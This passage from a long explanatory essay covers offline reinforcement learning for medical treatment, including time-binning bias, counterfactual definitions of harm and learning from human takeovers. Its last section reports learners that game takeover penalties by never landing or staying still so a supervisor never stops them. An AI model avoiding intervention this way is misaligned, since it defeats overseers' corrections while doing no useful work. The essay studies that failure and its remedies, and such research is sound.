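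More records can increase the effective sample size, but they cannot restore detail that researchers have discarded. Lee and colleagues prove that when a dataset merges patients with different histories into one category, the records are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if each action has the same weight for every history in that category. In the invented hospital, the treated patients' weights are 5 and 1.25, so merging mild and severe cases breaks the condition. The merged records give a survival rate of 67% for treated patients, however many records there are, but treating everybody would give 77.5%. The AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states. If doctors treated the sicker patients within a state differently, the sorting created a confounder out of information the hospital had recorded.

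### How often records agree with trials

Researchers can test their methods on questions that randomised trials have already answered. In a target trial emulation, they write down the rules of a trial, find patients in the records who would have qualified, and compare those who started one treatment with those who started the other.

The best-known effort, RCT-DUPLICATE (2023), copied 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. The project chose trials that mattered to regulators and seemed feasible to copy with those data, according to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the project's results and those of the original trials. For the 16 trials that the data allowed the project to copy most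 closely, the correlation was 0.93.

Their own review covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. Agreement was weaker across this wider range:

| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 closest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
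| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

The errors roughly cancelled out, with no significant overall tendency to overstate or understate effects. This is more reassuring about the method than about any single study. Imprecise studies also count towards the 79% more easily. Suppose a trial finds a 20% lower death rate with a drug (95% interval from 40% lower to 7% higher), and an emulation finds a 10% higher rate (from 20% lower to 50% higher). The pair counts as agreeing, although one estimate favours the drug and the other favours avoiding it.

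Every emulation in the review came after its trial's results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result may, even unintentionally, stop adjusting their analysis once they match it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the analysis of routine records came before the trial. Those analyses markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, though they did not have to follow the stricter rules of an emulation.

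These results are limited evidence about sepsis. Only two of the 106 pairs concerned intensive care, and a re-analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE found that starting treatment in hospital was one of three features associated with disagreement. The trials also compared one treatment strategy with another, whereas a sepsis policy involves a new choice every few hours. I expect records to be less reliable for such policies than these figures suggest.

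Errors in handling time can be enough to reverse a result. A Swedish registry study carefully copied the design of the IDEAL trial, which tested when to start dialysis, and also found that timing made almost no difference to mortality. Conventional analyses in the same study reversed the association because they mishandled when follow-up began and who had survived until then.

### The AI Clinician and its four-hour blocks

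Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018 and, in that study, evaluated it only on past records. They divided the records into four-hour blocks, which became standard in studies of learned treatment for sepsis. Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies, including the AI Clinician, and 11 of them used four-hour blocks, one alongside one-hour blocks.

In 2019 Jeter and colleagues objected that such coarse blocks of time could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Lu and colleagues later found that one-hour blocks led to a significantly different policy. A doctor has little reason to trust a recommended treatment that depends on the length of the blocks.

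Sun and Tang compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, using the same methods and the same group of intensive care patients. Policies trained on one- and two-hour blocks did best overall when the training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' habits. The pattern was different with another training method, so the study does not establish one best length. Sun and Tang also evaluated the policies by reweighting records, which gets harder as the blocks get shorter. An 80-hour stay contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions. If doctors' decisions match the new policy 90% of the time at each step, they match it for the whole stay in about 122 of 1,000 patients with four-hour blocks, and in fewer than one with one-hour blocks.

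A more basic error is to summarise a patient's state over the same block of time as the treatment that the state is supposed to explain. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg from noon, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 12:40, and the pressure then stays at 75 until four o'clock. The average for the block is about 71, which is acceptable for most patients. The doctor therefore appears to have given a vasopressor to someone who did not need it, because the average includes readings taken after the drug had raised the pressure.

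A clinician choosing a dose at noon can't know the patient's average blood pressure from noon to four. The system would have to use earlier readings, which mean something different from the averages it trained on. A robot log has the same flaw if it averages force readings and motor commands over the same second.

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) studied this misalignment in sepsis treatment and found a significant risk of bias. The usual remedy is to summarise the patient's measurements from the block before the treatment, so that none of them can reflect its effects.

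### Why moving the window does not cure the problem

The remedy prevents the learner from using future data, but it can also hide the reason for a decision. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined this in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, using the records of 12,238 intensive care patients receiving insulin infusions. They identified 39,342 occasions when a nurse or doctor raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 occasions when staff reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, with a median delay of eight minutes.

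Consider a patient whose glucose is 7 mmol/L all morning and jumps to 15 at one o'clock. Staff raise the insulin at 1:14, and by three o'clock the glucose is down to 9. With four-hour blocks, the two ways of pairing states with treatments both misrepresent the decision:

| Readings used to explain the dose | Recorded glucose | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Same block (noon to 4 pm) | 12, the average of 15 and 9 | Staff raised insulin at a glucose of 12, although the figure partly reflects the insulin |
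| Previous block (8 am to noon) | 7, followed by 12 in the next state | Staff raised insulin at a normal glucose, and glucose then went up |

In the second row, the high glucose reading prompted the extra insulin, but the record makes the reading look like a result of the insulin. A learning algorithm could infer that insulin raises glucose, or that patients with normal glucose need more insulin, and giving it to them can be fatal.

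The reversal happens whenever a reading and the response to it fall in the same block. If a reading is equally likely to come at any point in a block, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour block 77% of the time ($1 - 14/60$) and in the same four-hour block 94% of the time. This agrees with what Frost and colleagues found: over 70% of the pairs were reversed even with one-hour blocks, and more with longer ones. Short blocks help only if they are much shorter than the time staff take to respond.

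Averaging can also hide a dangerously low reading. For example, readings of 3, 6, 7 and 8 mmol/L average 6, which is normal. Several dose changes within a block merge into one too.

To find out how much this matters, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The patients came from a simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. A trained program acted as a competent but imperfect clinician, choosing a new insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained three learning methods on its records, either in their original form or divided into regular time steps. One method was plain imitation, and the other two were established forms of offline reinforcement learning. They reserved six of the virtual patients for the final test.

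The two reinforcement learning methods clearly beat the simulated clinician when they trained on the original records. With four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than the clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and they scored up to 60% lower than with the original records. Two-hour blocks were less harmful. The loss would matter to a patient because the score reflects time in a healthy glucose range and episodes of extreme glucose.

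The standard check on past records did not reveal this problem. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second model learns from the records to predict a policy's total reward. For policies trained on two- or four-hour blocks, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, probably because the second model learned from the same distorted blocks. If the blocks make a harmful dose look helpful, the policy chooses that dose and the evaluation scores that choice highly. With the original records, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

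The evaluation was also fairly accurate when the records were divided into ten-minute steps, the simulator's smallest unit, but most of the policies still failed to beat the clinician. A rate the clinician had set once for two hours became twelve separate decisions. The policy learned to rely on frequent corrections, which it could not always make in use. Even when it could, making more decisions gave it more opportunities for the compounding errors common in imitation learning.

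Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times of decisions. If $r$ is the reward collected between one decision and the next, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them, the learner's target for the value of a decision is

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the patient's next state and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A decision that lasts two hours then remains one decision with a two-hour consequence.

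The simulation probably exaggerates some effects and misses others. Its patients have only a few measurements, and the timing of its decisions does not depend on how ill they are. Real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, so the timing of their decisions carries information about the patient's condition. Keeping real times does not correct for unmeasured confounding, which was not a problem in the simulation.

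### Three human trials in fifty studies

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, and 43 had grouped their data into regular time intervals. Only one study explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions. For evaluation, 45 studies relied on past records alone, two used a simulator, and three tested their policy in a prospective trial with people.

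One of the three concerned insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their system on the records of 12,981 patients and used it to treat 16. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low glucose. But the trial had no control group, and glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, because hospitals closely monitor patients admitted with high glucose and regularly adjust their insulin.

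The second trial tested an app for men with urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the app adjusted pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules within preset safety limits, and sent uncertain recommendations to a clinician. After three months, the median number of leaks among 16 patients fell from seven a day to four. This trial also lacked a control group, and the condition typically lasts three to 12 months after surgery, so some of the men would have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues call the results exploratory.

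The third, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, tested controllers that adjust electrical stimulation of the brain in Parkinson's disease. Its data already came at regular intervals, so it avoids the problem of binning.

The insulin and incontinence trials show that hospitals can run such systems under supervision for a short time. The trials had 16 patients each, far too few to rule out rare harm. If none of 16 patients suffers a serious injury, the exact bound used earlier for robot trials, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, still allows a risk of up to about 17% per patient.

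A study can look much stronger than these without including a trial. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system trained on data from 5,228 patients. The researchers tested it on past records from two databases and asked senior doctors to rate its doses for 20 patients in a blind review. The doctors judged it at least as safe and effective as the human clinicians, and its doses were closer to those chosen by two endocrinologists than the doses patients had received were.

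The estimated benefit is much less certain. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the best estimated result on the internal test patients. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If all 200 models were equally good and their errors independent, the best estimate would be about 2.7 standard errors too high. GLUCOSE's estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points of reward on the internal test patients and 0.39 on the outside database, which was not used to choose the model. Some of the drop may come from differences between the hospitals, but 0.39 is the more believable estimate.

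Desman and colleagues also found that patients spent the most time in the healthy range when their clinicians gave the dose that GLUCOSE recommended. The doses matched 27% of the time in one database and 20% in the other. Wang and colleagues reported a similar pattern for their insulin system. How difficult a patient is to treat could explain this pattern, so it may not show that following the model helps. When glucose is steady, most competent clinicians and models will choose similar doses and the patient will do well. Unpredictable swings will lead to more disagreement and worse outcomes, regardless of whose dose is right.

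A randomised trial would separate these explanations, but it would have to be large to detect a difference in deaths. A trial needs about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in sepsis deaths from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. Randomising by doctor, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest for prediction models, raises the number because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need about 18,000 patients.

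## Defining harm by what would have happened otherwise

A trial in which deaths fall from 20% to 18% does not show whether the treatment killed anyone. It may have saved two patients in every hundred and harmed none, or saved 20 and killed 18 others who would have lived without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that a safe machine has to tell such cases apart, and that it cannot do so without counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened to the same patient under a different action.

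### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. If the fatal reaction to treatment 2 is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated, half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients.

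The definition compares the action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. If a person in situation $x$ had outcome $y$ after action $a$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $U$ measures how good a result is for the person, and $y^*$ is an outcome the same person might have had under the default. The formula gives the expected shortfall against the default, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit is the same formula with the difference reversed. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average gain in utility over the default, so adding equal amounts of both doesn't change the objective of a learner that maximises average utility.

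A harm-averse learner maximises $U - \lambda h$ instead, where $\lambda$ sets its harm aversion. It accepts a unit of harm only in return for more than $1+\lambda$ units of benefit. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5. The learner chooses treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. If only treatment 2 is available, the learner gives it when $\lambda$ is below 3 and withholds it when $\lambda$ is above 3.

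### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it, in a randomised trial so large that sampling error is negligible. The table shows three ways 100 patients could produce these results.

| | Recover either way | Recover only with the drug | Recover only without it | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| The two outcomes unrelated | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
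| As many harmed as possible | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

In every row, 70 patients recover with the drug and 50 without it. If the recovery rates are $p_1$ with treatment and $p_0$ without, the share of patients harmed lies between $\max(0,\, p_0 - p_1)$ and $\min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1)$, here 0 to 30%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because we observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. The 10% figure for harm from treatment 2 also depends on an assumption, because the recovery rates alone allow anything from 0 to 20%.

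Records of what patients choose outside the trial, and whether they recover, can narrow the range for the share of patients harmed. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives an example of a trial in which 49% recover with treatment and 21% without, so treatment could harm up to 21%. Suppose that in ordinary care 70% of patients choose the treatment and 40% of them recover, while 47% of the others recover without it. The trial averages cover both groups, so subtraction gives the missing rates. Patients who choose treatment would recover 10% of the time without it, and the others would recover 70% of the time with it. Treatment can therefore harm at most the 10% of choosers who would recover without it and the 30% of the others who would not recover with it, or 16% of all patients.

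Assumptions narrow the range further. If treatment does not lower the chance of recovery for any kind of patient, the limit falls to 11.5%. If treatment never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened, the limit falls to zero. Data can contradict these assumptions but cannot prove them.

### The theorem and its premises

Richens and colleagues prove that learners without counterfactuals will choose needlessly harmful actions after some shifts. The argument has four premises.

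1. The learner maximises the average of a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome. Ordinary rewards and human ratings of outcomes both fit this description.
2. Outcomes matter to the person. In some situation there are a default and two other actions, and the best result of any one of them is better than the worst result of any other.
3. The way actions produce outcomes may change. The learner may retrain afterwards, but it keeps the same scoring rule.
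4. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an average utility and a lower expected harm.

The conclusion is that, for every such scoring rule, some shift makes the learner choose a needlessly harmful action.

For example, suppose two drugs, A and B, both raise recovery from 50% to 70%. In the first of two possible worlds, A harms nobody and B harms 15% of patients. In the second, A harms 30% and B still harms 15%. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so any score based on actual outcomes ranks the drugs in the same order. A learner that prefers A does needless harm in the second world, and one that prefers B does needless harm in the first. If clinicians in the first world taught a learner to penalise deaths after B more heavily, that penalty would make the learner favour A in the second world, where A is more harmful, and retraining on new outcomes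 would not correct the mistake. A learner that maximises $U - \lambda h$ with the right causal model would choose the safer drug in both worlds.

Two points weaken the result. First, the proof excludes the default action from the choices. If doing nothing is the default and remains available, the theorem does not apply to a score that always favours doing nothing, since the default causes no harm by definition. Second, if the score is the patient's own utility, needless harm can occur only when two actions tie exactly, because otherwise every other action is worse than the one chosen.

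The biggest limitation is that the harm-averse learner needs the true causal model of the changed world. The theorem shows that outcome data cannot supply this model, because the two worlds produce identical data, and counterfactual reasoning does not by itself supply it either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the upper limit on harm when the model is unknown. This keeps harm within the chosen ratio to benefit, but the upper limit is 30% for both drugs, so the learner still can't identify the safer one.

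### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues apply their method to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model, fitted to data from randomised trials, predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default action is to give no drug. The dose with the highest average improvement is 19.3 mg, but with a harm aversion of $\lambda = 100$ the selected dose is 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% cuts it by 90%.

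These reductions are large only in relative terms, because the expected harm is tiny. With the paper's parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on a symptom scale that runs from 30 to 210, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, so even a harm aversion of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg. Harm here means only worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. It excludes side effects, which may be a much better reason to lower the dose. The model also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would be the same with and without the drug, which the trials could not check.

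### Choosing the default

Under this definition, whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the medicine is the standard treatment, and the standard treatment is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, so to find out whether the medicine itself did harm, one should compare it with no treatment.

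In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three critics object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This objection is decisive against minimising harm alone, but it has less force against $U - \lambda h$, which also counts benefits and favours treatment 2 over no treatment when $\lambda$ is below 3.

Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it causes them to end up below that level and worse off than under some alternative. If the default is a cure, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, since 20% die after it and four-fifths of those would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts treatment 1 as harmful even though it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Regulators and doctors usually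 judge a drug's risks against a placebo, and nobody could have known in advance which treatment would suit each patient.

A default also has to distinguish harming someone from failing to help. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues avoid calling this harm by setting the default as Robin having no clubs. If Batman had given Robin clubs every season, they would set the default as Robin having them. Richens and colleagues handle the case similarly, using a default action. Both accounts require someone to decide, before calculating harm, what Robin can reasonably expect.

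Harm is harder to define this way when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the simple comparison finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as harmful. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome, but Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose paths to suit the desired verdict.

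Richens and colleagues respond with a counterexample. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot him. The decision made no difference, but the rival definition lets one hold fixed the fact that the other sniper did not fire. On that assumption, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Neither definition gives an intuitive answer in every case without a judgement about what to hold fixed.

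### A robot that catches people

Suppose a care robot sees a woman start to fall. If it does nothing, she has an 80% chance of being unhurt and a 20% chance of breaking a hip. If it catches her, its grip will certainly bruise her. Suppose also that a bruise lowers utility by 1 unit and a broken hip lowers it by 10. Doing nothing then lowers utility by 2 units on average and catching her lowers it by 1, so a robot that maximises average utility catches her.

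With $\lambda = 2$, the robot's choice depends on the default:

| Default | Expected harm from catching | Expected harm from doing nothing | Score for catching | Score for doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.8 | 0 | −2.6 | −2 | Let her fall |
| Catching her | 0 | 1.8 | −1 | −5.6 | Catch her |

In the first row, catching her does harm in the 80% of falls where she would have been unhurt. The robot weighs that harm so heavily that it lets her fall, even though some falls break her hip. This is a perverse result for a robot meant to protect people. Its makers should make catching the default, or use a gentler catch if the robot is capable of one.

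Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a driverless car injures its driver, Bob, by steering into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. If the only alternative was a worse crash, they say the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob also depends, then, on which options its designers gave it.

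Richens and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can be measured directly in a simulation, because the random factors are known. A robot developer can replay the same simulated fall with and without the catch and count how often the catch made things worse, though the count is only as accurate as the simulation. Hospitals lack this advantage because they cannot give the same patient two different treatments from the same starting point.

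### Should doctors weigh harm that nobody can observe?

In medicine, the dispute is about whether to use such a measure at all. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that the bounds on individual effects are sometimes narrow enough to guide decisions about individual patients, and that doctors should weigh the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. Watson and Beckers express this as a rule to treat only if the probability of benefit is more than $1+\lambda$ times the probability of harm.

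Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, object that nobody can know a treatment's effect on an individual, even after seeing the outcome. They defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to individual harm will in general let more people die. In the last row of the earlier table, the drug helps 50 of every 100 patients and harms 30. A doctor with $\lambda = 1$ would withhold it because 50 is less than twice 30. As a result, 20 more of every 100 patients would fail to recover.

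No hospital could check which deaths its doctors had caused in this sense, so it could never find out whether the policy was achieving its aim. Even if a death caused by a doctor is worse than one caused by a disease, this is a strong reason to prefer the standard rule for life-and-death decisions, at least when nobody can tell in advance which patients a drug will harm.

When doctors can tell which patients a drug would harm, the two sides mostly agree. If all 30 harmed patients carried a particular gene, a trial would show that the drug lowers the carriers' recovery rate, and the standard rule would already advise against treating them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, report a general result that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm. Watson and Beckers clarify its scope: trial data and records together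 can prove that a treatment harms some patients only if its average effect is negative among those who would choose it or among those who would not. An ordinary comparison of averages would also reveal that negative effect.

The approaches can still recommend different decisions when harm is possible but unproven. In Watson and Beckers's example, treatment raises recovery by 28 percentage points, and a doctor with $\lambda = 2$ needs to know that it harms fewer than 14% of patients. Based on the trial alone, it could harm up to 21%. Adding the records lowers that limit to 16%, which is still too high for the doctor to decide. Assuming that treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery brings the limit down to 11.5%, which is low enough to justify treatment, whereas the standard rule would have recommended treatment based on the trial alone.

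The measure can also count an ineffective treatment as harmful when recovery depends on chance. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovering with or without an inert pill, and the two outcomes are independent. The probability that the patient would recover without the pill but not with it is then 25%, which the measure counts as harm. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm from an ineffective treatment as a reference point when setting $\lambda$.

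Their November 2026 study is a worked example with hypothetical patient records, and the aripiprazole doses come from calculations on an existing model. Neither study used the measure to treat patients or control a robot.

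## How machines learn from human takeovers

A person who takes over from a machine makes a quick counterfactual judgement that the machine would do something worse if left alone. Suppose a robot arm has spent 40 seconds picking up a plug and now grinds it against the edge of a socket. The operator takes the controls, pulls the plug back, lines it up and lets go. A learner can infer up to three things from her takeover: the arm's last movements were unacceptable, pulling back and realigning was a better response, and whatever the arm did while she left it alone was tolerable.

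Some methods train the machine only to copy the human's corrections. Others train it to avoid takeovers, without using the corrections. Several recent methods add a separate reward for finishing the task, so that the machine can become better than the person who corrected it.

### DAgger and its linear bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) as a remedy for compounding errors, which can make the extra cost of plain copying grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives its steps in symbols:

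1. In round $t$, run a mixture of the expert's policy $\pi^*$ and the learner's current policy $\hat\pi_t$:
$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t .$$
Here $\beta_t$ is the expert's share of control, which usually starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0.
2. Record every state reached, whoever was in control.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data from all earlier rounds and train the next policy on the whole collection.

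To see why this helps, let $J_t$ be the expected cost of a run in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. $J_0$ is then the expert's cost and $J_T$ the learner's. The runs behind $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$ differ only in who acts at step $t$, and the expert takes over immediately afterwards in both. If a single wrong action can add at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over next, and the learner errs at step $t$ with probability $\hat\varepsilon_t$ in the states it reaches itself, then

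$$J_T - J_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t - J_{t-1}\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\hat\varepsilon_t = u\,T\,\hat\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\hat\varepsilon_t$. With $T = 100$, $\hat\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 0.5. Doubling the length of the task raises this limit to 1, while the limit for plain copying with the same error rate rises from 10 to 40.

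The bound is useful only if the learner's error rate is low in the states it reaches itself, so DAgger collects expert labels in those states. Under the paper's assumptions, the policies' average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy on all the collected data, so at least one of them must do about that well in the states it reaches. If the network cannot represent any policy that fits the expert's answers, $\hat\varepsilon$ stays high no matter how many rounds are run.

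If even the expert can't repair a mistake, such as a dropped glass or a cut artery, one wrong action can cause as much loss as failing the whole remaining task. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing video game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Crashes in a game are harmless, but a hospital could not let a half-trained policy choose doses just to ask a doctor afterwards what the right ones would have been.

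### HG-DAgger

DAgger is also unnatural for people, who have to keep giving the right steering angle while the car steers differently. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the supervisor watches the robot, takes over when they judge that it is performing badly, brings it back to a good state and returns control. The learner then trains on the original demonstrations and the actions recorded during takeovers.

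This is easier for people and lets them prevent some accidents during training, but the linear bound no longer follows because the supervisor labels only some of the learner's states, and the error rate in the others is unknown. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) also points out that HG-DAgger ignores when the supervisor chose to step in, so the learner may become good at correcting its mistakes without learning to avoid them. For example, a robot arm could learn to pull back a jammed plug but keep jamming it.

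### Breaking the link with the brake light

Labels for the states a learner itself reaches can also correct causal confusion. In the earlier driving example, the network that relied on the brake light was wrong in 60 of 6,000 recorded frames, and the one that relied on the view of the road was wrong in 120.

If the network that copies the light then drives for another 6,000 frames in a simulator, it never starts to brake, so the light stays off. If the human driver would have braked in 30% of those frames, DAgger collects 1,800 examples in which the light is off but the label is "brake". Copying the light is now wrong in 1,860 of the combined 12,000 frames, or 15.5%. If the road-watching network errs at the same rate as before, it is wrong in 2%, so further training favours watching the road.

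While the network is driving, the light no longer depends on the driver's decisions. Letting the network drive is therefore much like intervening on the light, and the network's mistakes produce the combinations that the original recording almost never contained.

HG-DAgger breaks the link more slowly. The light comes on again once the person takes over and brakes, so only the first frame or so of each takeover contradicts the shortcut. In a ten-frame takeover, that is one frame in ten, compared with one in a hundred in the original recording. Brief takeovers may therefore weaken this kind of shortcut more per frame than long ones.

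### A lander that never lands

Imitating corrections makes sense only if the corrections are good. RLIF, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, avoids this assumption by treating the takeover itself as feedback. The learner gets a reward of −1 when a person takes over and 0 at every other step. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a takeover ten steps ahead lowers the value of the present action by about 0.90. RLIF therefore penalizes the movements that lead to a takeover, which HG-DAgger doesn't do.

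But a policy that nobody ever stops gets the highest possible total reward, 0, whether or not it achieves anything. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor that stops it for descending too quickly near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure when a simulated robot had to open a cabinet. For the first 3,000 training steps, RLIF did about as well with takeover penalties alone as with an added reward for success. After that, the version without the reward quickly got worse, because it had learned mainly to avoid takeovers.

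Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. They describe each policy by $d(s,a)$, the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with early steps weighted more heavily. The possible $d$ form a many-sided solid, and a policy's takeover rate is a linear function of $d$. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore form one face of the solid, $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$. This face may be a single point or may contain a huge range of good and bad policies.

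How informative the takeovers are depends on how much the policies on that face differ in real performance:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle ,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, which the learner does not know. A small gap means informative takeovers. If landing is worth 1 and hovering 0, a supervisor who stops only fast descents leaves a gap of 1, since both gentle landing and endless hovering avoid takeovers. If the supervisor also stops a lander that hovers for too long, and landing gently is the only option left, the gap closes. At one extreme, stopping every action that differs from the expert's leaves only the expert's policy. At the other, stopping one bad action in one state rules out very little.

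Takeovers by safety supervisors tend to be uninformative in this sense. If a worker presses the stop button whenever a robot arm comes too close to her, the robot learns little about how to assemble a gearbox, and it can avoid being stopped by staying still.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for instance from imitation. It maximises

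$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and $\omega$ is a small weight.

Suppose the old policy descends with probability 0.8 and hovers with probability 0.2 at each step. The penalty is $\omega \ln(1/0.8) = 0.22\omega$ per step for always descending and $1.61\omega$ for always hovering. With $\omega = 0.001$ and no discounting, the total penalty is 0.02 for 100 steps of gentle descent and 0.16 for 100 steps of hovering, compared with 1 for a takeover. The learner will depart from the old policy to avoid a takeover, but if two behaviours both avoid one, it picks the behaviour closer to the old policy, which in this case is descending to land.

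In simulated landings, RIFT was much more reliable than RLIF even when the supervisor was late or made mistakes:

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF, successful landings | RIFT, successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reliable | 62% | 99% |
| Always 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 95% of the steps that call for a takeover | 53% | 97% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

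Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by 14 to 20 percentage points, so the small differences between them mean little. RIFT also did better than RLIF with two simulated walking and running robots.

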